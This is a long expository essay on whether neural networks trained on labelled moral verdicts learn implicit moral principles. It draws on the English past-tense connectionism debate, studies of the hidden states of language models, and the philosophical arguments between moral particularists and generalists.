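# Whether Neural Networks Trained on Moral Verdicts Learn Implicit Principles

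## Moral classifiers and the question of what they learn

A moral classifier is a neural network that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict, such as "permissible" or "wrong", without giving reasons. Its builders collect cases, label each with a verdict, and train the network until its outputs match the labels, without writing in any moral rules. If the training goes well, the network also gives fitting verdicts on cases outside the training set, which a stored list of answers could not do. It has therefore learned something general, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this includes moral principles.

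The question predates today's language models. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality does not depend on principles, faced the objection that if that were true, nobody could learn right from wrong. Dancy replied in 1999 that neural networks might be able to apply what they had learned from old cases to new ones without using any general rule. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), the philosopher Marcello Guarini recounts this exchange and treats Dancy's suggestion as a hypothesis that one can test by building such a network and examining its internal workings.

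### How a network learns verdicts

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts the units into input units, which receive the case, output units, which give the result, and hidden units in between. Each hidden unit multiplies every value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, if $x_i$ are the input values, the value of hidden unit $j$ is

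$$h_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i\right),$$

and the output is $y = g\left(\sum_j v_j h_j\right)$. The functions $f$ and $g$ stay the same throughout. Only the weights $w$ and $v$ change in training, so whatever the network learns, it holds in them.

Cases have to be converted to numbers before a network can train on them. In Guarini's network, for instance, each phrase of a case has its own list of numbers, and the target output is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. The target is −1 for "Jill kills Jack to make money" and 1 for a killing in self-defence that also saves many innocent people.

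Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. Suppose the network returns 0.3 for the killing for money. The label is −1, and the gap between the two is the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that made it practical to train hidden units. It takes a measure of the error, such as $E = \frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$ with $t$ for the label, works out how much $E$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes $E$ smaller:

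$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Training then moves to the next case, and after many passes through the whole set the outputs are close to the labels. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that the hidden units come to represent important features of the task during training, although nobody has specified them.

Guarini points out that the training algorithm and the equation for each unit's value are rules, but not moral rules, so a network does not have moral principles just because it follows them. The formula above has no terms for killing or harm. The same formula can train a network to sort photographs of faces into male and female, and if someone swapped every 1 and −1 in the moral cases, it would train the network to give the opposite verdicts just as readily. Whether a trained network contains a moral principle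 depends on what its weights have come to do, which the rule for adjusting them does not determine alone.

### Hidden states, embeddings, directions and probes

When a trained network processes a case, each hidden unit takes a value, and the list of these values is the network's hidden state for that case. Guarini's network has 24 hidden units, so each hidden state gives the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space, called the similarity space. The network treats cases that lie near each other in this space as alike.

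Language models also have hidden states, but far more of them. OLMo-2 1B, a small model with openly available weights, computes 2,048 numbers at each of its 16 layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). To represent a whole sentence as a single point, a researcher has to condense these numbers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages over all the tokens, while *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses only the hidden state at the last token. The position of a case in a language model's similarity space therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of method, which is hardly an issue for a network with 24 units.

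An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. A language model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, and every later layer adds its results to that list. Some models also condense a whole sentence into one embedding, so researchers can measure how close two sentences' embeddings are.

A direction is a line through the space of hidden states along which some property increases. To find how far along it a case lies, one multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the direction for wrongness were (0.6, 0.8). A case at (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a case at (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2, so the first case lies further towards "wrong". A common way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of cases that lack the property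 from the average hidden state of cases that have it. Yu and colleagues do this for several kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists representations that do not fit it. Even where a direction works well, the model may represent the same concept in other ways that nobody has found, so a direction for wrongness may not capture the model's whole concept of it.

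A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden states to predict some property of the input, without changing the network. Researchers first used probes to look for grammar and word meaning. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review, traces the method to work from 2015. If a probe can tell moral from neutral sentences that it was not trained on, the hidden states carry information that separates them. Reblitz-Richardson trains probes that have one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state, plus a constant, and interprets the weights as the direction in which moral content increases.

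A probe can find information in a network but cannot show that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes information that is available in a representation from information that has a causal role. The distinction matters here because a standard that does not affect verdicts is not an implicit principle in any useful sense. Researchers test whether information is used by steering, in which they add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

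### Three kinds of system

The evidence about moral classifiers comes from systems that differ in where a moral regularity could have come from.

The simplest moral classifiers are small networks trained only on verdicts. The main example is Guarini's network, which judges cases of killing and allowing to die. Its weights start out random, so any moral structure in it must come from the labels or from the way the researcher coded the cases. The coding contributes more than one might expect, because it separates the morally relevant features of each case (agent, act, motive and consequence) before training begins.

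Developers build some moral classifiers by taking a large model already trained on a great deal of text and training it further on people's verdicts about everyday situations. Delphi, which answers moral questions in plain English, is the best-known example. If such a model treats promise-breaking consistently, it may have learned to do so from the verdicts or from its earlier training.

In pretraining, the main phase of their training, language models learn to predict the next token in text that is full of praise, blame and argument. They get no verdict labels in this phase. Most models that the public uses then go through instruction tuning, which trains them to respond to requests.

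Yu and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, 14 in all, and concluded that moral directions form during pretraining and that later training changes them selectively. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also in 14 models. Instruction tuning had little effect on how the response to moral test items was divided among the heads, but it did change the overall size of the response. The size fell by between 13% and 48% in four small models, while among three larger ones it fell in one and rose in two. Tuning on moral verdicts could well have a different effect from instruction tuning.

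Findings about one kind of system may also fail to apply to another. If a small network learns to count killing against an action, then labels and a convenient coding are enough to produce that pattern, but a language model has to identify the killing from a sentence and may reach its verdict differently. A failure in a small network is likewise weak evidence against a large one. A line for wrongness in a language model may reflect how people write about wrongdoing, which a network trained only on coded phrases could not have learned. Barez and colleagues find fairly good support for the idea that separately trained models come to share some computational patterns, but weaker support for the idea that their internal representations converge. Architecture, data and the course of training can all make those representations differ, so even a complete account of one model might not apply to the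 next.

### Standards, generalism and particularism

Whether a network has learned a principle depends on what counts as a principle. Philosophers use the word in two quite different senses, and the example of killing in self-defence illustrates the difference.

Suppose "killing is wrong" is a total standard, a rule without exceptions. If Jill killed Jack, she did wrong, and no further fact can change that, not even that Jack was about to kill her. Anyone who thinks she acted permissibly must give up the standard or add an exception to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that "killing is wrong except in self-defence" soon needs an exception of its own, for people who overreact.

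Now suppose that "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard. Killing always counts against an action, but other features may outweigh it. That Jill was defending her life counts in favour of what she did, and if it counts for more than the killing counts against, the action is permissible. The killing still counted against it, and the standard needs no rewriting. Guarini, who also uses this example, fixes only the direction in which a feature counts and lets the amount vary from case to case; fuller versions add conditions that switch a feature's contribution on or off. (Other writers call total standards "absolute" and contributory ones "pro tanto".)

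The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that contributory standards specify what each consideration contributes but not how to balance the contributions. A person balances them by judgment, while a network that had learned contributory standards would have to do so through its weights.

Generalism is the view that moral judgment depends on principles, whether total or contributory. Particularism is the view that it needs none, because how a feature counts depends on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humor may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Particularists hold that moral reasons vary in the same way. Some also deny that there are any true moral principles, but the more modest claim that good judgment can do without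 principles is the one relevant to neural networks.

*Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) explains that generalists and particularists disagree about how best to understand ethical reasoning, not about which actions are right, so they may agree about every case put to them. Even a long list of sensible verdicts from a network may likewise fit both views, which is why so much of the research looks at hidden states.

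### The candidate answers

One answer is that the network has learned implicit principles. On this view, certain features always push its verdicts in the same direction. Killing, for example, might always push them towards "impermissible". A standard like this shapes the verdicts even though it is never stated.

Another possibility is that the network has learned similarity without principles. It would then give a new case the verdict that prevails among nearby cases in the similarity space, and no total or contributory standard would determine how the cases are arranged there.

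The network may also have learned neither. Its verdicts may rest on words or other surface features that correlate with a verdict in the training data but are not moral reasons for it. The verdicts would then be right only where those features and the moral reasons happen to occur together.

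## The past-tense debate over rules inside neural networks

Cognitive scientists have argued since 1986 about whether a network that behaves as if it followed a rule contains that rule. Their test case is the English past tense, which, unlike morality, has a main rule that everyone can state: add "-ed" to the verb. The verb's last sound determines whether the ending is pronounced as a "t" (walked), a "d" (jogged) or an extra syllable (patted). About 180 verbs are irregular, including "go" (went), "sing" (sang) and "hit" (hit).

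Children pick up the rule without being taught it. The psychologist Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children who learn an invented verb such as "rick" tend to say "ricked", which they cannot have heard before. Children also say "goed" and "comed", often after a period of correctly saying "went" and "came". Many researchers concluded that children acquire a rule and apply it too widely. Few speakers can state when each pronunciation of the ending is used, so the rule would have to be implicit, as a principle inside a moral classifier would be.

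### The 1986 network

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show that a network could learn to form past tenses without a stored rule. They were arguing against the view that the mind stores the rules of language as explicit instructions, in a form or place that speakers cannot inspect. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular cells can be described by a simple rule. The cells form because balls of wax press against one another, and nothing in that process contains the rule.

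Rumelhart and McClelland's network takes the sounds of a verb and returns the sounds of its past tense. A simple network needs a fixed number of on-or-off values as input, but words vary in length and the order of their sounds matters, so they broke each word into overlapping triples. "Came" becomes start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. English allows more than 40,000 such triples, too many for the computers of the time, so they described each triple by the kinds of sound in it. For example, "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" fits k–ay–m and many other triples. They kept 460 of these descriptions. The network receives each word as the set of descriptions that fit its triples, plus many that are wrong about one of the outer sounds. They included the inexact descriptions to make the codes of similar words overlap more, so that what the network learns about one verb also affects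 how it handles others.

There are 460 input units, 460 output units and a connection from every input to every output, which makes 211,600 weights. There are no hidden units. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs in the usual way, but the total, $\text{net}_i$ for unit $i$, only sets the probability that the unit comes on:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{net}_i - \theta_i)/T}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random its behaviour is. Training compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the weights from all active inputs go up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1. If it is on and should be off, the changes run the other way. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes regular verbs from irregular ones.

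Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network in two stages. They first took it ten times through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and took it through all 420 another 190 times. By the end of the first stage the network did well on the common irregular verbs, but its performance on them dropped as soon as they added the new verbs. For about twenty rounds its output fitted over-regularised forms such as "gived" and "gaved" better than it fitted "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children go through a similar sequence from "went" to "goed" and back. The network also matched children in some finer details, such as preschoolers' tendency to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense.

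A miniature network shows where the dip comes from. It has eight inputs and eight outputs, and each input pattern turns on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule is to keep the first two units and swap the last, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on these two patterns alone. After 20 rounds it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time, having learned the patterns as two unrelated facts. They then trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them regular. Within ten rounds, the weights that swap 7 and 8 had grown so strong that the network applied the rule to the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. By 500 rounds it was nearly always right, because the weights from inputs 1 and 4 had become strong enough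 together to override the swap, while other adjustments kept similar patterns such as 1-5-7 regular. The same set of weights ended up producing both the rule and its exception.

Rumelhart and McClelland tested the large network on 86 uncommon verbs that they had held back from training. They froze the weights and let the network produce any string of sounds. They counted a form as an answer if its strength passed a threshold of 0.2, so a verb could have several answers or none. Of the 72 regular verbs, 60 had the correct past tense among their answers, and for 48 it was the only answer. The network never added the wrong variant of "-ed". For the 14 irregular verbs, it mostly produced forms like "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged".

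Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child could learn the past tense without ever working out what the rule is, or that there is one. They agreed that rules describe speech quite closely, but denied that the mechanism producing speech has to contain them.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince published the main reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, two years later. They counted the failures in the same results on unseen verbs. For 24 of the 72 regular verbs, the network either had no answer above the threshold or had a wrong one, sometimes alongside the right one. It had no answer for "jump" or "pump". It gave "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour", "squawked" for "squat" and "typeded" for "type". For "slip" it gave "slept", presumably by analogy with "sleep" and "keep".

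Rumelhart and McClelland defended their network by noting that children also make mistakes. Children in Berko's study gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, and that children eventually outgrow these mistakes anyway. No adult has trouble forming the past tense of "soak", so a theory that accounts only for immature speech doesn't explain the ability that children eventually acquire.

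They traced many of the errors to the network's lack of variables. The rule "add '-ed' to the stem" contains a variable, "the stem", which stands for any verb, whatever it sounds like. The network only associates particular sound features of the verb with particular sound features of the past tense. It produces a weak answer for a new verb that shares few features with the training verbs, and may produce a garbled one for a verb whose features point to different past-tense forms. A moral classifier could have the same defect. It might label every killing in its training set as wrong because of details those killings share, yet have no rule that applies to killing whatever the details.

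Other objections concerned the coding of the verbs. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and languages often change one such form into the other. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so they get the same code, and no amount of training can teach the network that one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". The network could also learn to reverse the sounds of every word as easily as to copy them, though no language forms words by reversal. Pinker and Prince considered this a serious fault because a theory of human learning ought to explain why people learn some patterns and not others.

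Pinker and Prince also examined the dip in the learning curve, which was supposed to be the best evidence for the network. The errors began exactly when the share of regular verbs in the training set jumped from 20% to 80%. They found no such jump in records of four children's speech, where about half of the verbs the children used were regular at every stage. Such a jump is even less plausible for plural nouns. A boy named Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots", but irregular plurals are so rare in English that they can never have dominated his vocabulary. The same network could have produced almost any curve with a different order of training, so its resemblance to children on this point came largely from the schedule its builders had chosen.

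### Words and rules

Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers use two mechanisms, a position later known as the words-and-rules theory. A rule produces the regular past tenses by adding a "d" sound to any stem. The "d" then becomes a "t" or gains a vowel after some stems because of general facts about English pronunciation, which also explain why the plural ending sounds different in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". Speakers memorise the irregular forms one by one. A form retrieved from memory blocks the rule, so an adult who knows "went" does not say "goed".

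If this is right, only irregular verbs should show the effects of memory. People remember words better if they are frequent or resemble other words. The ten most common English verbs are indeed irregular, and many rarer irregular verbs belong to families such as "sing", "ring" and "spring". An irregular past tense can also sound strange because it is rarely used. Few people are comfortable saying "I forwent the pleasure", although "forgo the pleasure" sounds fine. The past tenses of rare regular verbs don't sound strange in this way.

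The rule should work for verbs that resemble nothing in memory. Pinker and Prince borrow an example from the linguist Morris Halle. The last sound in the German pronunciation of "Bach" occurs in no ordinary English word, but an English speaker who can pronounce it knows that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in a "t" sound. The rule can apply even when a verb resembles an irregular one. In the 1920s people began to say "broadcasted" and "joy-rided", despite "cast" and "rode". According to the theory, speakers treated these as verbs made from nouns, and such verbs have no irregular past tense in memory to block the rule.

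Supporters of networks rejected the sharp division. McClelland and Patterson argued that such a rule should apply in the same way to every verb, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency, and that children should acquire it suddenly. In their reading of the evidence, children instead acquire the regular past tense gradually, and its use is sensitive to both sound and meaning, as network models predict.

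Gradual learning is weaker evidence against rules than it may seem, because a rule learner can be gradual too. Pinker and Prince had already sketched a simple one. It forms a candidate rule from each verb it is given, merges candidates that make the same change, and strengthens a rule by 1 each time a verb fits it. An answer's score is the rule's strength multiplied by how well the verb matches the rule's conditions. Suppose the irregular pattern for "speak" matches it at 0.75 and has a strength of 1, while the regular rule matches it at only 0.2 and has a strength of 2. The learner produces "spoke", which scores 0.75 against 0.4 for "speaked". Once the regular rule reaches a strength of 4, "speaked" scores 0.8 and the learner produces that instead. A purely rule-based system thus goes from correct forms to over-regularised ones for much the same reason as the network did, so this behaviour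 cannot be used to tell which kind of system produced it.

### Networks that implement, replace or revise rules

Even if a network handled every verb perfectly, it would still be unclear how the network related to a theory stated in rules. Pinker and Prince distinguished three possible relationships.

A network implements a set of rules if it carries out their steps, as a computer's chips carry out its program. One can describe the computer exactly by its circuits or by its program. If the network people use to form the past tense implements rules in this way, then the linguist's rule describes it exactly.

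A network replaces rules if nothing in it corresponds to their parts. The rules may still predict most of what the network does, but they are only approximate, and an exact account has to describe its units and weights. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky held a view of this kind about rules in general.

The remaining possibility is that a network revises the rules. One can still understand it as performing operations on meaningful parts, but no one would have proposed those parts or operations without looking at networks.

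Pinker and Prince took Rumelhart and McClelland to be claiming that networks replace rules, but they thought the 1986 network mostly revises them. One can extract from it a theory of language in which forming the past tense means exchanging one unordered set of sound triples for another. That theory is odd but clear enough to test, and they considered it false.

They also distinguish two ideas that the honeycomb comparison conflates. Rumelhart and McClelland had argued against rules that are written down somewhere for the mind to consult, but a rule can also be built into a network's connections. For example, if every input unit has a weight of 1 to the matching output unit and 0 to all others, the network copies whatever enters it. It is correct to say that this network follows the rule "copy the input", although it contains no statement of that rule. Finding no written rule in a network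 therefore does not prove that the network does not implement one.

Pinker and Prince suggested asking why a network has its structure to tell whether it implements rules or replaces them. For example, the blurring in the 1986 code changed the outer sounds of a triple but never the middle one. Units and weights don't require this. It helps because English sound patterns depend on single sounds and their immediate neighbours, which linguists know from the theory of rules. A network that replaced rules would have to get its organisation from a simple learning procedure and its data alone.

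In a September 1988 letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that networks of the 1986 type, taken as a definite theory, explain some facts and fail to explain others. But if defenders widen the class to include networks that can do anything, they argued, the networks explain nothing until someone says which rules they implement. Replying to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed such networks were incapable of learning the rule, and that the issue was what people learn and how they learn it.

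### Invented verbs and graded rules

Berko's method, now called the wug test after one of her made-up words, became the standard way to compare theories. Someone who has memorised "walked" gives the same answer as someone who applies a rule to "walk". But speakers can't have memorised the past tense of an invented verb, so they have to produce it from whatever they have generalised.

The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes used the test in 2003 to question the assumption that there is only one regular rule. Their paper, *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, describes a computer model that learns many rules, some general and some very narrow, and gives each a confidence score based on how often the rule is right and how many verbs it could apply to. *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) illustrates the idea with the invented verb "gleed". A rule learned from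 "want", "need" and "start" adds a syllable to verbs ending in "t" or "d" and yields "gleeded". Another, learned from "read", "lead" and "breed", changes the vowel and yields "gled". Both rules apply, and the model uses their confidence scores to predict how good each result should sound.

Some of the narrow rules also add "-ed". If nearly all verbs with a certain ending are regular, the rule for that ending gets a very high score, and new verbs with the ending fall in what Albright and Hayes called an island of reliability. Their model therefore predicts that some regular past tenses sound better than others. The words-and-rules theory predicts no such difference, because its rule applies to every stem in the same way.

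Albright and Hayes chose invented verbs that didn't sound strange as English and that lay in an island for regular forms, in one for irregular forms, in both or in neither. In one experiment, people heard each verb in a dialogue and produced its past tense. In another, they also rated ready-made forms, such as "scrided", "scrode" and "scrid" for "scride". People treated the four groups of verbs differently, for both regular and irregular forms.

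That result would also fit a speaker who has no rules and relies on resemblance to known verbs. Albright and Hayes therefore built a rival model that stores verbs and judges a new one by its overall similarity to them. In the rule model, the verbs behind a rule must all share a particular feature in the same place, such as a final "d". In the similarity model, one stored verb may resemble the new one in its first sound and another in its vowel, and both count. The rule model fitted people's answers better. Rules can be graded too, so graded behaviour does not show that a system works by similarity.

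### Later networks on the same tests

Many linguists thought the 1988 critique had settled what networks could do with language. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but argued that the network side's interest in the statistics of language had spread widely. Researchers later repeated the old tests on much stronger networks.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, a design engineers developed for machine translation. One part reads the verb sound by sound and builds up hidden states. The other produces the past tense one sound at a time and can look back at those hidden states at each step. The design keeps the order of sounds, so it doesn't need triples, and it learns its own embedding for every sound. They trained it on 80% of a set of 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular,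 and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

The network got 99.8% of the training verbs right overall and 97.6% of the irregular ones. On verbs outside the training set, it got 98.9% of the regular ones and 28.6% of the irregular ones right. The low accuracy on unseen irregular verbs is understandable, because a person who had never heard of "throw" would probably also say "throwed". The network made no errors like "membled", although it did turn "try" into something like "traud". Albright and Hayes's model, trained on the same verbs, got every unseen regular verb right but never ranked an irregular form first, even for irregular verbs in its training set.

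Kirov and Cotterell contrast these results with an accuracy of about 67% for the 1986 network on English verbs, which somewhat understates that network's performance. The figure matches its results on unseen regular verbs, where it produced only the correct form for 48 of 72. It made almost no errors on the verbs in its training set. The improvement is still large, and it removes the objections based on poor performance or on the coding, but it does not settle whether the newer network has a rule. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately left that question aside because, they argued, any system that picks up predictable patterns may be called rule-governed.

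They did claim that their network resembles people on invented verbs. For each past-tense form in Albright and Hayes's data, they compared the network's probability with the share of people who produced it. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The rule model scored 0.35 and 0.36.

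Corkery and colleagues found that this advantage depended largely on chance. They trained 20 networks of the same design from different random starting weights, ten on each of two lists of verbs. All learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but on the invented verbs their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. For a given verb, the networks usually ranked the same form as most likely, but seldom the same form as second most likely.

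Perhaps each network should be treated as one speaker, so that only a group of networks should match a group of people. To test this, Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and drew 100 answers per verb from each. The group followed the broad trends in the human data, such as more irregular answers for verbs that resemble many irregular ones, but still fit individual verbs poorly. People preferred an irregular form for only one verb ("chind", which they left unchanged), while the networks preferred one for four verbs. The table gives some of the correlations, which are rank correlations for the forms people produced and linear correlations for their ratings.

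| Compared with people's answers | Rule model | Single networks (average) | 50 networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms produced, regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Forms produced, irregular | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ratings, regular | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, irregular | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The 2003 rule model did better than the networks in six of the eight comparisons that Corkery and colleagues made. Stopping training early brought the networks closer to people on invented verbs, with correlations of about 0.5, but the networks then got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

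The same researchers also examined the network's hidden states, as others have done with moral classifiers. The network had grouped verbs by their final sounds, so that "strip", "grip" and "trip" lay close together, and it had separated the sounds that call for each of the three pronunciations of "-ed". This fits the idea that the network answers by similarity, and some invented verbs got the same kind of past tense as their neighbours. "Spling", which lay among irregular verbs, became "splung", but "stip" became "stup" even though it lay among regular verbs. Knowing which verbs lay near each other was therefore not enough to predict the network's answers.

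English makes it hard to tell a rule from a habit of using the most common ending, because "-ed" is both regular and by far the most frequent. German plurals avoid this problem because none of the several endings covers a majority of nouns, and some linguists regard the rare ending "-s" as the regular one. In *Inflecting When There's No Majority* (2020), McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez collected German speakers' plurals for invented nouns. The speakers varied a great deal, and they used two of the endings more often for nouns that sounded unusual, as one would expect of a default rule. Encoder-decoders learned the ending that speakers produced most often, but they did not reproduce the speakers' variety or their special treatment of unusual nouns. In 2022, Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann compared a wider range of networks on both the English and the German task. They found some evidence that the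 transformer, the design behind today's language models, comes closer to people than the older encoder-decoders do, but also that changes which make a network more accurate do not always make it more human-like.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested which theory best predicts a network's behavior, whether or not the network resembles people. They studied how GPT-J, a language model with publicly available training data, turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". They fitted a rule-based model and an analogical model to that training data, then compared each model's predictions with GPT-J's choices. The two did equally well for types of adjective that nearly always take the same ending, but the analogical model was clearly better for types that vary. GPT-J was also sensitive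 to how often individual words had occurred in its training data, even where the pattern is regular, which a rule that ignores individual words would not explain. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy. This is good evidence about one model and one pattern in English, but a language model could still handle other patterns by rule.

### What carries over to moral verdicts

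The most useful lesson for moral classifiers is to test them on new cases for which rival theories predict different verdicts. Corkery's networks were nearly identical on the verbs they had learned and quite different on new ones, so a high score on familiar cases shows little about what a network has generalised. New cases do not help much either if every theory predicts the same answer, as happened with GPT-J's regular adjectives. An ordinary murder has the same problem, because a contributory standard against killing, resemblance to other murders and a reaction to the word "murder" would all lead to the verdict "wrong". One case that could separate these explanations is a killing that otherwise resembles the permissible actions in the training set and is described without any word that usually goes with condemnation. It also helps to follow Hofmann and colleagues and build the rival explanations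 as working models from the same training data, because "rule" and "similarity" are otherwise too vague to predict much.

The distinction between implementing, replacing and revising rules also applies to moral classifiers. A classifier would implement the standard "killing always counts against an action" if its weights made killing push every verdict towards "impermissible". It would revise the standard if a slightly different feature had that effect, such as one that covers both killing and abandoning someone in danger and has no name in moral philosophy. The classifier would have an implicit principle in either case, but checking only textbook principles would not uncover the second. If the standard summarised most of the verdicts but nothing in the network corresponded to it, it would describe the classifier's behaviour without being part of how the classifier works.

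Other parts of the debate apply less well to moral verdicts. Linguists disagreed about how speakers form regular past tenses, but they agreed on what the regular past tense is, so they knew which rule to look for and could call "membled" an error. No moral rule is agreed on in this way. If a classifier condemns most killings but accepts some that its builders would condemn, it may have failed to learn the principle, learned a more complicated one, or picked up a disagreement among the people who supplied the verdicts. The closest equivalent in the past-tense research is a verb like "scride", which has no correct past tense, so researchers can only compare a network's answers with the spread of human responses. A good match shows that the network resembles people, but not that it is right.

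Moral exceptions also differ from grammatical ones. Nothing about going explains why its past tense is "went", so speakers have to memorise it. But there is a reason why killing in self-defence may be permissible, and a person who grasps it can apply it to cases nobody has described before. A moral version of the words-and-rules theory, with one rule against killing and a memorised list of permitted killings, would leave out that ability. A memorised past tense also replaces the regular one completely, so "went" keeps no part of "-ed". Under a contributory standard, however, the fact that an action kills someone still counts against it even when other considerations outweigh that fact. An experiment that looks only for blocked rules would miss this, because it would treat every permissible killing as a case where the standard did not apply.

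Particularists would add a more basic difference. Everyone in the past-tense debate agreed that English has a regular pattern, so a network without the rule still had to reproduce the rule's results. If particularism is true, morality may have no such pattern, and lacking principles would not be a defect in a classifier.

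## The case that learned verdicts rest on implicit principles

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), set out the objection that nobody could learn morality if it had no pattern. Dancy had tried to answer this objection by pointing to neural networks, in a reply published a year before their chapter. Their argument is about how people learn to use the word "right", but each step also applies to a network that learns from labelled cases.

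### The pattern argument

The argument starts from the way moral verdicts depend on descriptive facts, which are facts we can state without moral words. In the example that opens Jackson, Pettit and Smith's chapter, we learn that an action breaks a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment. Philosophers on both sides generally accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a broad version of this dependence known as supervenience.

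People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply it to actions they haven't been shown. If they do this better than chance, right actions can't be a random collection and must have something in common that a learner can pick up. Suppose a teacher walked down a street and tossed a coin to decide whether to call each house "dax" or "not dax". A pupil could memorise the answers for the first fifty houses but would do no better than chance on the next one.

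Some particularists deny that right actions share anything one could describe in non-moral terms. As Cullity and Holton (2002) explain in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, these particularists argue that no finite list of our descriptive concepts picks out exactly the actions that a moral concept covers, so the moral is "shapeless" from the descriptive point of view. Following Wittgenstein, they add that someone can go on using a word in the same way without following a rule that can be stated independently of the word. On this view, a pupil learns to see what right actions have in common, which is just that they are right.

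That reply is much harder to give for a network. A moral classifier receives only a description, coded as numbers, so if it does well on new cases it must have found some regularity in the descriptions. Shapelessness might still hold for human vocabulary. As Cullity and Holton remark, the argument for it relies only on our lacking descriptive concepts that match the moral ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that such concepts are impossible. Training may give a network a descriptive feature that matches a moral concept but that no language has a word for.

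So the crucial step looks sounder for networks than for people, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Jackson, Pettit and Smith wanted to show that there is a pattern in what is right, whereas a network's success shows only that there is a pattern in the labels. That pattern might come from the habits of the people who labelled the cases or from the wording of the cases.

### How long a principle can be

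The last step of the argument is that if there is a pattern, it can be stated as a principle. This step is too easy if any generalisation without exceptions counts as a principle. Suppose we fully describe a right action and the world around it. By supervenience, any action that fits the whole description is also right. Joining such descriptions for every possible right action gives a generalisation without exceptions, but neither side counts it as a moral principle. Väyrynen (2023) explains in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that such a description includes facts irrelevant to rightness, such as whether the action took place east of Hollywood, and that it may be too complex for a human being to think.

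Every trained network has a rule of this sort, because its formula and weights together determine a verdict on any case it is given. Guarini's network has several hundred weights and a large language model has billions, so nobody could use the list of weights as a moral premise. Some of the weights will also reflect accidents of the training set. If such a list counted as a principle, every trained network would have learned one, including a network trained on coin tosses.

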